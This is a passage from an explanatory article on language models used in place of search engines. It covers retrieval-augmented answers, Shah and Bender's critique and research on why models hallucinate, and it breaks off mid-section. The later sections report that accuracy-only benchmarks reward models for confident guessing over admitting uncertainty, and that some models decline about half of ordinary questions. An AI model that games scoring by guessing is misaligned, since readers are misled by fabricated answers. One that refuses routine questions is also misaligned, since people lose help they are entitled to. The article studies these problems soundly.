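# Language Models as Replacements for Search Engines: Ungrounded Answers and the Pollution of the Web

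## What does it mean for a language model to replace a search engine?

A search engine finds documents in a large collection, usually the web, in response to a query. For about 25 years, it usually returned a ranked list of links, and the person searching decided which ones to open. A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies now combine the two. A person types a question and gets a *generated answer*, which is text that a language model writes in reply and that appears above the list of sources or in place of it. Google puts such a summary, the *AI Overview*, at the top of many results pages. People also ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT things they would once have typed into Google.

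The practice has critics, above all Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who argued in *Situating Search* (2022) that people who interact less with sources find it harder to verify what they read. How much this objection applies depends on what the model is doing, because "using a language model for search" can mean several different things.

### How a search engine finds pages

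A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler visits web pages, copies them and follows their links to other pages. The search engine builds an index from these copies. This is usually an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. It also records how often the word appears on each page and in what positions.

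Suppose someone asks a search engine, "What are the health benefits and risks of red wine?" The engine looks up the words and finds the pages that contain them, perhaps many thousands. It scores each page for relevance and lists the pages in order of score, each with a title, a link and a short extract. The score combines many signals. A rare word counts for more than a common one, a word in the title usually counts for more than a word in the body, and links from other sites are evidence of a page's standing.

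An inverted index has no information about meaning, so a search could miss a page on "Merlot and heart disease" if the query used different words. Newer engines therefore also store each page as a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Even so, *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) observed that the basic sequence of indexing, retrieving and ranking had hardly changed in decades.

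### How a language model writes

A language model works from probabilities. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, define it as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of *n* words is the product of these steps:

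P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In practice the units are often fragments of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model assigns high probability to text that people wrote. In a chatbot, hidden instructions precede every conversation and steer the style of the replies.

Training a language model produces parameters but no catalogue of documents. A model may continue "Red wine contains" with "alcohol" because many pages did, but it has no dependable record of which pages those were. Its answers therefore lack *provenance*, the record of where information came from and in what context it was published. Continuing text in this way can also produce a *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. The output, whether true or false,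 is *synthetic text*, meaning text produced by a language model rather than a person.

### Four uses of a model in search

The least visible use of a language model is as a component of the search engine. The model may rephrase the query, add synonyms to it, or process it together with each candidate page to adjust the ranking. Search engines did this long before chatbots became popular. It changes the order of the results but adds no synthetic text to the list.

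At the other extreme, in *closed-book answering*, the model replies from what it learned in training and looks nothing up. Metzler and colleagues published a reply of this kind to the red-wine question. They judged it coherent and focused, but it gave the reader no context or indication of how authoritative or complete it was. Such a reply also can't include information newer than the training data.

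In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, the system fetches documents that match the question, adds their text to the model's input and has the model write its answer from them. Google's AI Overviews use RAG. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model works with the company's ordinary ranking system and its database of facts to write them.

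An agent goes further by choosing its own searches. Given the wine question, it might search separately for heart disease, cancer and official drinking guidelines, read the results, and search again if they conflict. Ryen White of Microsoft Research pointed out in *Answer Engines Redefine Search* (Communications of the ACM) that the traditional ten links suit people's limited attention, whereas a model could work through thousands of documents without needing them ranked.

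For the person who asked about red wine, the differences look like this:

| Use of the model | What the reader sees | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden component | A ranked list of pages, each with an extract | Each page, with whatever it discloses about author, publisher and date |
| Closed-book answering | A few fluent paragraphs on benefits and risks | Nothing on the screen; checking means starting a new search |
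| Retrieval-augmented generation | A short answer with links, often above the usual list | Whether each linked page backs the sentence beside it |
| Agent | Often a longer report with many links | The cited pages, at more effort; what the agent read and left out is harder to see |

The last two arrangements offer the reader a *grounded* answer, one whose claims are supported by identifiable sources that the reader can check. Including a link is not enough, because the linked page must support the claim. If an answer states that wine raises blood pressure and the linked page discusses only cholesterol, the statement is an *unsupported claim*, even if it is true. Xu and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model writes from retrieved pages. Retrieval helps, but the search can return poor pages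 and the model can misreport good ones.

An AI Overview can also draw on sources outside the list of results beneath it. Xu and colleagues collected Overviews in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in them were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A reader who scrolls down to compare will often be looking at different sources.

### The 2021 proposal to do without the index

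Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the search engine and adds a language model that writes an answer from the retrieved documents. In May 2021, Metzler and three colleagues at Google proposed the more radical step of having one model do all of the search engine's work.

Metzler and colleagues started from the premise that people with a question would like to consult an expert, but a search engine gives them a ranked list of references that takes effort to work through. The direct answers that search engines already displayed were extracts from pages, text by human editors, or simple facts from a database that covered a fraction of the web. A language model could write the fuller answer people wanted, but it could not justify what it wrote by pointing to documents. Metzler and colleagues therefore called such models "dilettantes." They used "domain expert" to mean a system whose results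 match a human expert's in quality, whether or not it has real understanding.

In this design, training the model replaces building the index, and running the model replaces retrieval and ranking. An ordinary language model learns associations between words. The proposed "corpus model" would also learn associations between words and documents, and between documents. One way to attempt this is to give every document an identifier that the model can read and generate like a word. Given a query, the model could then return a list of identifiers, as a search engine returns a list of results. Given a question, it could write an answer, and given an identifier, it could summarize that document or list related ones. Because the model would connect statements with documents, it could cite sources as it wrote, much as a good Wikipedia article does for each factual claim.

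Replacing the search engine with a language model was also attractive for engineering reasons. A conventional engine runs many separate models on top of its index, such as one to interpret queries and another to rank pages. A single model might do all of those jobs, work across languages, combine text with images, and learn a new task from a few examples.

The paper included a disclaimer that it was a research proposal, not a roadmap for any Google product, and much of it discusses problems nobody yet knew how to solve. Shah and Bender counted a dozen challenges in it, including invented content. Metzler and colleagues wrote that hallucination could produce "strange, untrue, or downright offensive outputs", and that developers would have to deal with this before people could trust the system as they trust a human expert.

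Getting a language model to cite its sources was difficult. Developers could let the model write freely and add references afterwards, but the references might not match the text. Training the model to write and cite at the same time seemed likely to give better results but to be harder.

A model is also harder to keep current than an index, which can quickly add a new page and drop a deleted one. A model that trains on new documents may lose some of what it learned from old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Making it forget one particular document is even harder, though privacy law may require it. The web also holds billions of documents, and storing an identifier for each could make the model far larger. Bad results are harder to fix too, because engineers often cannot tell what to change in a neural network, whereas with a word-based engine they can usually find the cause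 and write a rule to correct it.

Metzler and colleagues wanted a language model that replaces a search engine to give answers that draw on authoritative sources, show where their information came from, avoid bias, represent a range of views and use language the reader understands. They added that even defining a measure of quality to cover all this was a difficult research problem.

The products that followed gave cited answers but did not rely on a single model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the search index, which largely solves the problems of updating and deletion, because the index can change when a page changes without any change to the model. RAG helps much less with matching the text to its citations. In mainstream products, the language model therefore replaces the list of results that people read, but not the system that finds the pages.

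### From snippets to AI Overviews

Search engines showed answers on their results pages long before they used language models to write them. From the mid-2010s, Google displayed "featured snippets", passages copied word for word from a web page and placed above the other results with a link.

In May 2021, the month of the Metzler paper, Google announced two language models that were steps in the same direction. LaMDA was for open-ended conversation, and MUM (Multitask Unified Model) was for questions that would normally take several searches. Google's example was a hiker who has climbed Mt. Adams and asks what to do differently to prepare for Mt. Fuji.

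OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first it answered without searching the web, and it gained web search later. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing that retrieved pages and cited them. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, later renamed Gemini, the following month. Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and then added AI Mode, a conversational form of search. By July 2026 it had merged the two into a single search experience, its chief executive told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

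AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode had over 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report that DoNews relayed in December (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

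These are the companies' own counts, and they measure different things. Anyone whose results page includes an AI Overview counts as a user of it, whether or not they wanted it or read it. ChatGPT's users choose to go there, but many of them are writing essays or code. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave a more telling number in November, when he said that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many search-type queries as Google. That figure comes from 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026), a Chinese financial news item that gives little provenance for it and does not define a search-type query. The item ends with a note that AI generated it from third-party data.

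ChatGPT's growth has not visibly shrunk Google. Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that in October 2026 Pichai credited AI features with the strongest annual growth in Google queries in five years. But search habits are changing. According to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, and many lead to a follow-up question.

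An ordinary Google search is much more likely to produce a generated answer if it is phrased as a question, such as "is red wine good for you?", than if it is just "red wine". Xu and colleagues issued 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026 and got an AI Overview for 64.7% of the questions, 9.5% of the other queries, and 13.7% overall. A year earlier, the marketing firm Semrush had reported a higher overall rate of nearly 20%. The difference probably reflects different mixes of queries more than any cutback by Google, since most trending searches are not questions.

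Google is now moving towards agents. In May 2026 it announced "information agents" for paying subscribers, which run continuously in the background and watch for whatever a person has asked about. Rijo reported in October that agents able to make bookings and purchases would come to Search next.

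## Why do critics say language models make poor search tools?

Shah and Bender published *Situating Search* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. They were responding to the 2021 proposal to replace the search index with a single model, and to Google's announcements of LaMDA and MUM. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) they returned to the subject, this time with working chatbots to consider. The argument of the two papers runs roughly like this:

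1. A language model learns from text alone, so the only information it has is about which word forms tend to occur together.
2. Its answers are therefore plausible strings of words, and their fluency is no evidence that they are true.
3. Readers treat fluent text as meaningful anyway, and trust it more when it sounds like conversation.
4. People search in order to explore, compare and learn, as well as to look things up.
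5. For those purposes they need to see a range of sources in context, and to put in some effort of their own.
6. A system that replies with one generated answer hides the range, strips away context and removes the effort.
7. Such a system is therefore a poor general replacement for a search engine, even if it handles simple lookups well.

Critics base their argument on two claims, one about what a model can learn from text and one about why people search. Shah and Bender consider the second more important.

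### What a model can learn from text

The claim about models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding). They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Under this definition, understanding means working out i from e. Someone who hears "open the window" has to connect the words with a window and with what the speaker wants done to it. A second relation links each expression to its standing meaning, the part that stays the same in every context. Standing meaning also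 has to connect with the world.

A model trained only on text gets many examples of linguistic expressions but none of what their writers intended to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between the two, and that more text wouldn't help.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages, and A takes the reply as sincere. Later, a bear chases A, who has only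 some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a leading language model of the time. One reply was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals", and it never produced eight. They argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

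*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that people are taken in by a language model's text because of how they read. Readers make sense of language by guessing what the writer believes and intends, and they do this out of habit even when there is no writer. Much of the coherence they find in the text therefore comes from them. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning.

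The 2021 search proposal listed reasoning about arithmetic, geography and time as an unsolved problem. Shah and Bender called this a category error, because nothing in a language model's design handles such reasoning. They wrote that "no reasoning is involved" when a model gets a sum right, because it has merely happened to assemble the relevant strings from its training data.

### Computer-checked proofs

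That last claim no longer holds. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, with a research system that ran a non-public model from Anthropic. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof builds on other mathematicians' ideas, but nobody had written it down before, so the model can't have copied it from its training data.

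Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication within the same month.

Bender and Koller's original argument is harder to refute because they limited it carefully. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training also included photographs, labelled examples of how sentences relate, or computer code with tests of what it should do. Developers now train models on images, on people's ratings of answers, and on problems where a program can score each attempt. Today's systems therefore arguably fall outside the 2020 argument, in which case it has little bearing on the products people use for search.

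Proving a theorem also doesn't require understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, which involves recovering what a speaker intends. The parrot comparison is still disputed on grounds like these. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls it "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and her co-author Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

A better reply for the critics is that a proof comes with a check that ordinary answers lack. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He believed it anyway because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it, and neither reason depends on the model being trustworthy. Four of those experts had already written their own account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis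 Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

Lean can check formal proofs because they have a rigid structure. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom of logic or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Under this rule, if the sequence already contains A and "A implies B", the next line may be B. A program can therefore verify every line without knowing what the theorem is about.

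When a model produces a bad proof, the proof checker Lean rejects it, and only computing time is wasted. No such check exists for answers to "Is red wine good for you?", so a bad answer goes straight to the reader, and it can look exactly like a good one.

People who are searching are usually less able than experts to check a model's answer. They are asking because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when it is wrong. An expert can sometimes catch errors when there is no formal checker. Willison (2025) quotes Aaronson's account of working with GPT-5 in September 2025. The model gave a wrong answer, Aaronson told it how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it produced something useful. Another mathematician, Idrissi (2026), describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* giving any promising argument from one model to two or three others with instructions to find the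 flaw, then reading it critically as well.

The reply supports a narrower version of the critics' second step, which is that a model may reason well and still give a false answer, and the reader can't tell from the prose. It doesn't restore the claim that models do no reasoning, because a checker can only accept or reject a proof, and blind guessing would never have found this one. Researchers have to measure how often models reason well but answer falsely, since an argument about form and meaning can't settle that.

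### Why people search

The other half of the argument applies to any system that replaces a list of sources with an answer, however capable it is. Shah and Bender call the goal of expert-quality answers a technologist's dream. They object that the 2021 proposal described this goal as "long-promised" without citing any evidence that users had asked for such answers.

Critics start from the information scientist Gary Marchionini's division of search into looking things up, learning and investigating. "How tall is Mt. Fuji?" is a lookup, but Google's example for MUM, the question about preparing for the climb, goes beyond that. The hiker may not know what to worry about, and will probably revise the question several times while reading and learning what to ask for.

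For a finer classification, Shah and Bender use a framework that Nicholas Belkin and co-authors developed in the 1990s. It describes what a person is doing along four dimensions, each with two options:

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Method of interaction | Searching for something known | Scanning a list or collection |
| Goal | Selecting items that meet some criterion | Learning about an item, or about what exists |
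| Mode of retrieval | Specifying an item already identified | Recognising a suitable item on seeing it |
| Resource | The information itself | Descriptions of it, such as what kind of source it is |

The four dimensions have two options each, which gives 16 combinations that Belkin and co-authors called information-seeking strategies. Someone who wants a particular report and knows its title is searching, selecting, specifying, and looking for the information itself. Someone who browses a library shelf to see what kinds of books exist on a subject is scanning, learning, recognising, and looking at descriptions.

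The strategies need different support. One correct result best serves the person who knows the title, while the person at the shelf needs many varied results, with enough detail to tell them apart. People also change strategy during a search. A mattress buyer might begin by browsing, with little idea of what mattresses cost or which features matter, and later filter a shop's list by price and size. Shah and Bender complain that a system designed to return an answer treats all 16 strategies like a search for a known title.

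They worked through five of the 16 in detail by imagining a user and reasoning about what a chatbot would do. They ran no system and tested no users, and they say they relied on their own interpretation to match people's intentions to strategies. Shah made a broader claim in an interview with UW News, the University of Washington's news service, saying that such a model could handle "maybe a couple" of the situations. The framework is useful for showing what a single answer might fail to provide, but it includes no data on how often people use each strategy, so it can't show how large the loss is.

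### The tenant and the caller

The first of two cases that illustrate the framework is a tenant at risk of eviction who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web has relevant pages from state and local government, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies that make money from people in trouble. The tenant is scanning and learning. At this stage, they mainly want to know what kinds of help exist and who offers them, rather than get one organisation's phone number.

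A tenant looking at a list of search results sees several names, can recognise a government address, and may notice that one of the organisations charges a fee. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to blend text from any mixture of these pages and attach a link or two that had no reliable connection to the text. The tenant would then have no way to work out what the options are.

RAG has weakened part of this case. A system that writes from retrieved pages is more likely to link to the right one, and it can list five organisations and say which are charities. A frightened tenant might find that easier to use than ten links. But the system still selects what the tenant sees. If it repeats a predatory company's description of itself as fact, or leaves out the city's legal aid office, the tenant can't tell from the answer.

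In the second case, a person in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The person doesn't know that each service accepts only patients of certain hospitals or members of certain insurance plans. A librarian would know to ask about insurance first. A search engine's results would show the names of the hospitals and insurers, so the person might still realise that the choice matters.

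Shah and Bender thought a chatbot would probably produce a phone number, possibly not a real one, without saying who could use it. They reasoned that the web is full of pages telling "you" to call at any time, and only the context of each page shows that "you" means that hospital's patients. They thought a chatbot would need advances on the level of science fiction to replace the librarian.

That prediction now looks wrong, because a chatbot can ask about insurance before it replies, though only testing can show whether a given product does. The criticism about lost context holds up better, and Bender experienced the problem firsthand. UW News reported that in March 2020 a friend of Bender's needed medical advice but was afraid of catching Covid in an emergency room. Bender searched Google for an advice nurse, saw a snippet with a number for the University of Washington, trusted the institution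 and passed the number on. After a long wait on hold, the friend reached a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan.

In that episode, which involved no chatbot, Google copied a true statement from a real page and showed it without the surrounding text that limited who it applied to.

### What a single answer can hide

The most striking examples in both papers come from Google's featured snippets and answer boxes of 2021. They show what happens when a search engine takes a passage out of its original page and presents it as the answer, but they are poor evidence about what language models can or can't understand.

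In October 2021 a Twitter user posted Google's result for a search about seizures next to the University of Utah page it came from. The page listed things not to do when someone has a seizure, under the words "Do not:". Google had turned the list into a paragraph and dropped those two words, so the warnings read as instructions. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* adds that the problem went away apparently because the university took down its accurate list and pointed readers to a short video instead.

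Questions that rest on a false assumption are another example. In 2021, people who asked Google "What is the ugliest language in India?" got an answer box naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak in the south of the country. Linguists call an assumption built into a question a presupposition. "Did you stop smoking?" presupposes that the person once smoked, so someone who never did has to reject the question, because both "yes" and "no" would be misleading. The question about India presupposes that some language is the ugliest. By answering it, Google accepted that premise and made somebody's prejudice look like a fact.

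Bender told UW News in 2022 that taking issue with such questions was something a language model "really can't do". Like the claim about reasoning, this is a claim about ability, and relying on it is risky. A generated answer can include a correction, while a plain list of links can't dispute the question but doesn't endorse it either.

Shah and Bender also argue that an answer suggests to people that they can stop searching, while a list of links gives them places to look next. This matters even for simple lookups, which Shah and Bender think a chatbot might otherwise handle well. In an example they borrow from other researchers, a person who takes the painkiller OxyContin asks how many drinks they can have tonight. A confident, wrong reply with no visible source could be dangerous. Product labels may add to users' confidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once offered a "Precise" style, which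 a user might reasonably have thought guaranteed accuracy, though it didn't.

An answer that draws on many sources can hide how much they disagree. The 2021 proposal would have answered controversial questions by presenting several views. Shah and Bender reply that readers also need to know how widely people hold each view and what kind of source supports it. Without that information, a fringe claim can appear as credible as a well-supported one.

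Critics have a related worry about bias. Search engines had this problem long before chatbots. The scholar Safiya Noble documented how Google searches for "Black girls" returned pages of links to pornography. But a person looking at a page of results can ask where they come from and what is missing. A single answer in an even tone gives the reader less to question, and it separates any prejudice it contains from the people who hold it.

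Bender, Gebru and colleagues explain how prejudices get into the training data. The developers of GPT-2 gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia found that 8.8% to 15% of its contributors were women or girls. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One large collection excluded every page with any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which probably also removed pages by and for gay and transgender people. These figures describe the data for models that companies have long since replaced, but web text over-represents some groups for reasons that have little to do with which model is trained on it.

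The last loss is *friction*, the small effort of opening and comparing sources. Designers usually try to remove it. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, Shah and Bender argue that some friction is useful because it gives people a chance to understand where results come from, question them, and refine or withdraw their original question. The tenant who opens three websites and finds that one of them wants a payment learns something a summary might have left out. The argument is plausible, but they present it as a belief, supported by an essay by Jeremy Pickens, and leave the testing to user studies.

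Most of these objections would still apply if the claim about form and meaning were wrong. A model that understood every page on the web and never made a mistake would still have to select what to fit into three paragraphs, and the tenant would see only what it selected. People would still get less practice in judging sources. The text would also have no author. Bender, Gebru and colleagues stress that readers assume someone is accountable for what they read, and that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any such person. A model's skill at mathematics doesn't change that, although the company that deploys it could accept responsibility.

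Only the objections about ability depend on the technical claim. Critics predicted, for example, that a chatbot couldn't ask about insurance or reject a bad question. Such predictions can turn out to be wrong as models improve, and some already have.

### The case for direct answers

Some of the best evidence for language models as search tools comes from their critics. Shah and Bender call existing results pages "clearly insufficient", because publishers of misinformation can use search engine optimisation to rank beside credible sources. Shah told UW News that "do your own research" are the most dangerous four words, and that in practice most people type in some keywords and click on whatever confirms their existing views, which search engines keep supplying. If that is right, many people do little to compare the sources in a list of links, and a careful summary of the evidence might serve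 them better.

People also care a lot about speed. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* describes a survey by Jaime Teevan and colleagues of more than 1,300 online workers who had used Bing. 61% couldn't imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality, and almost a third always wanted fast results. In another study, users of the academic search engine Baidu Scholar ranked responsiveness as its most important quality. Both studies are only about how quickly a system responds, and a generated answer may take longer to appear than ten links. But they suggest that few people would choose extra friction.

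The claim that nobody had asked for such a system looks weaker now that so many people ask ChatGPT questions they used to ask Google. Its popularity shows that the demand was real, though not that the answers are good for the people who use it.

Conversation may be most helpful to people who struggle most with ordinary search. In a randomised experiment published in 2016, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues asked 89 adults with varying levels of health literacy, the ability to find and use medical information, to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria. Among those with low health literacy, 33% succeeded with a conversational agent and none succeeded with the regular search engine. The group was small, and the agent predated today's language models and guided people's searches, so the experiment is evidence for dialogue more than for generated answers. Even so, the result counts directly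 against the view that a results page leaves people better equipped, because a list of sources only helps people who can use it.

Language models can also rewrite an answer in simpler words for children or for people reading in a second language. Shah and Bender accept this benefit but point out that the more someone needs the simplified version, the less able they are to check it against the original.

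The critics don't reject every use of language models in search. They have little objection to a model that helps classify or match documents behind the scenes, and they accept some loss of transparency when a model rephrases queries, because the person still gets real pages to read. They also find two chatbot uses fairly convincing: writing computer code, which the programmer can run to see whether it works, and recovering a name on the tip of one's tongue, such as the title of a half-remembered film, which an ordinary search can quickly confirm. In both cases the person can easily check the answer, much as mathematicians can check a proof with the software Lean.

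Shah and Bender grant that including links to sources in generated summaries reduces the risk somewhat, depending on whether people open them. They prefer a set of tools, or one flexible system, that supports all 16 strategies and keeps sources in view. Bender also wants more support for libraries, which *Information Access as a Public Good* (Bender, 2024) describes as public places where trained staff help people find and make sense of what they need. A librarian may well give a direct answer too, but usually after asking a few questions about what the person is trying to do.

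## Why do language models give ungrounded answers?

Language models give ungrounded answers for different reasons depending on whether they have looked anything up. In closed-book answering, the model has only what it learned in training, and when that isn't enough, it often produces a plausible guess. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model also has retrieved pages, but the pages may be poor or the model may misreport them.

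### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed account of closed-book errors. The researchers, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

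Language models can pick up errors from the web text they are trained on, but Kalai and colleagues show that they would make mistakes even if every statement in their training data were true. Training rewards a model for matching the patterns in text, and some facts follow no pattern. A sentence that begins "Her birthday is" nearly always ends with a date, so the model learns to write a date there, but a person's name doesn't indicate which date is correct. The model can get it right reliably only if the training data included that person's birthday, preferably more than once.

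The proof compares writing with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training text with random errors from E, half and half. Any language model can take this test. It passes a statement as valid if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Its mistakes on the test then set a minimum for its mistakes in writing:

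error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test, so each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model classifies an error as valid, it must assign that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its weight.

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each correct one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. δ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to statements above the cut-off, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. A model that misjudges 10% of the birthday statements on the test will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them.

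Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such errors are using an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. It will usually supply a date anyway, because the text it imitates usually includes one. After this first stage of training, a model should therefore be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

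In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training data repeat them so often. Details from an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting may appear only once. This is a problem for closed-book search because people often look for details that few pages contain, such as which insurance plans a particular advice nurse accepts.

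Rarity doesn't explain every error. The titles of books and papers tend to appear many times, on authors' websites and in other people's reference lists, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong one. The researchers suspect the model is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models can also miscount letters because they process fragments of words rather than individual letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

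The mathematics also uses a rather crude notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that the 2025 analysis extends. In that framework, a fact is anything the training documents could contain, so a model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 analysis separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training data contain only valid statements. Real web text also contains errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher.

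### Tests that reward guessing

All of this describes a model after its first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors, and this helps. Kalai and colleagues blame many of the remaining errors on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about a birthday. On average, a guess earns:

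- 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 if a wrong answer costs nothing
- 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 if a wrong answer costs one point

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also gets zero, guessing improves a model's expected score however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine.

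On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it ranked below o4-mini because its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they checked also score by accuracy and give no credit for abstaining.

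This explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on other people's leaderboards. Developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training. But a more cautious model may get a lower headline score, which gives companies a real incentive not to release one.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess what an acronym means but decline to guess an elevator's weight limit. They concede that people rarely specify how confident they want an answer to be, so a search product would have to estimate the stakes itself.

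*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. Under that definition, a model that refused to name the ugliest language in India would be abstaining.

A model can abstain from answering a question and still give false information. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and examined 64 replies in which they abstained. Eleven of these (17.2%) contained false or invented information about something related. One small model said the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then gave the date and airport of a supposed collision involving a Delta shuttle train.

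Models can hallucinate less by declining to answer more often, but a model that declines too often is useless. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both showed knowledge of 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which few people would tolerate from a search engine.

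### Scores from memory

The most recent closed-book figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis that consists of hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

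Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy but a lower net score. The published measures imply roughly this breakdown:

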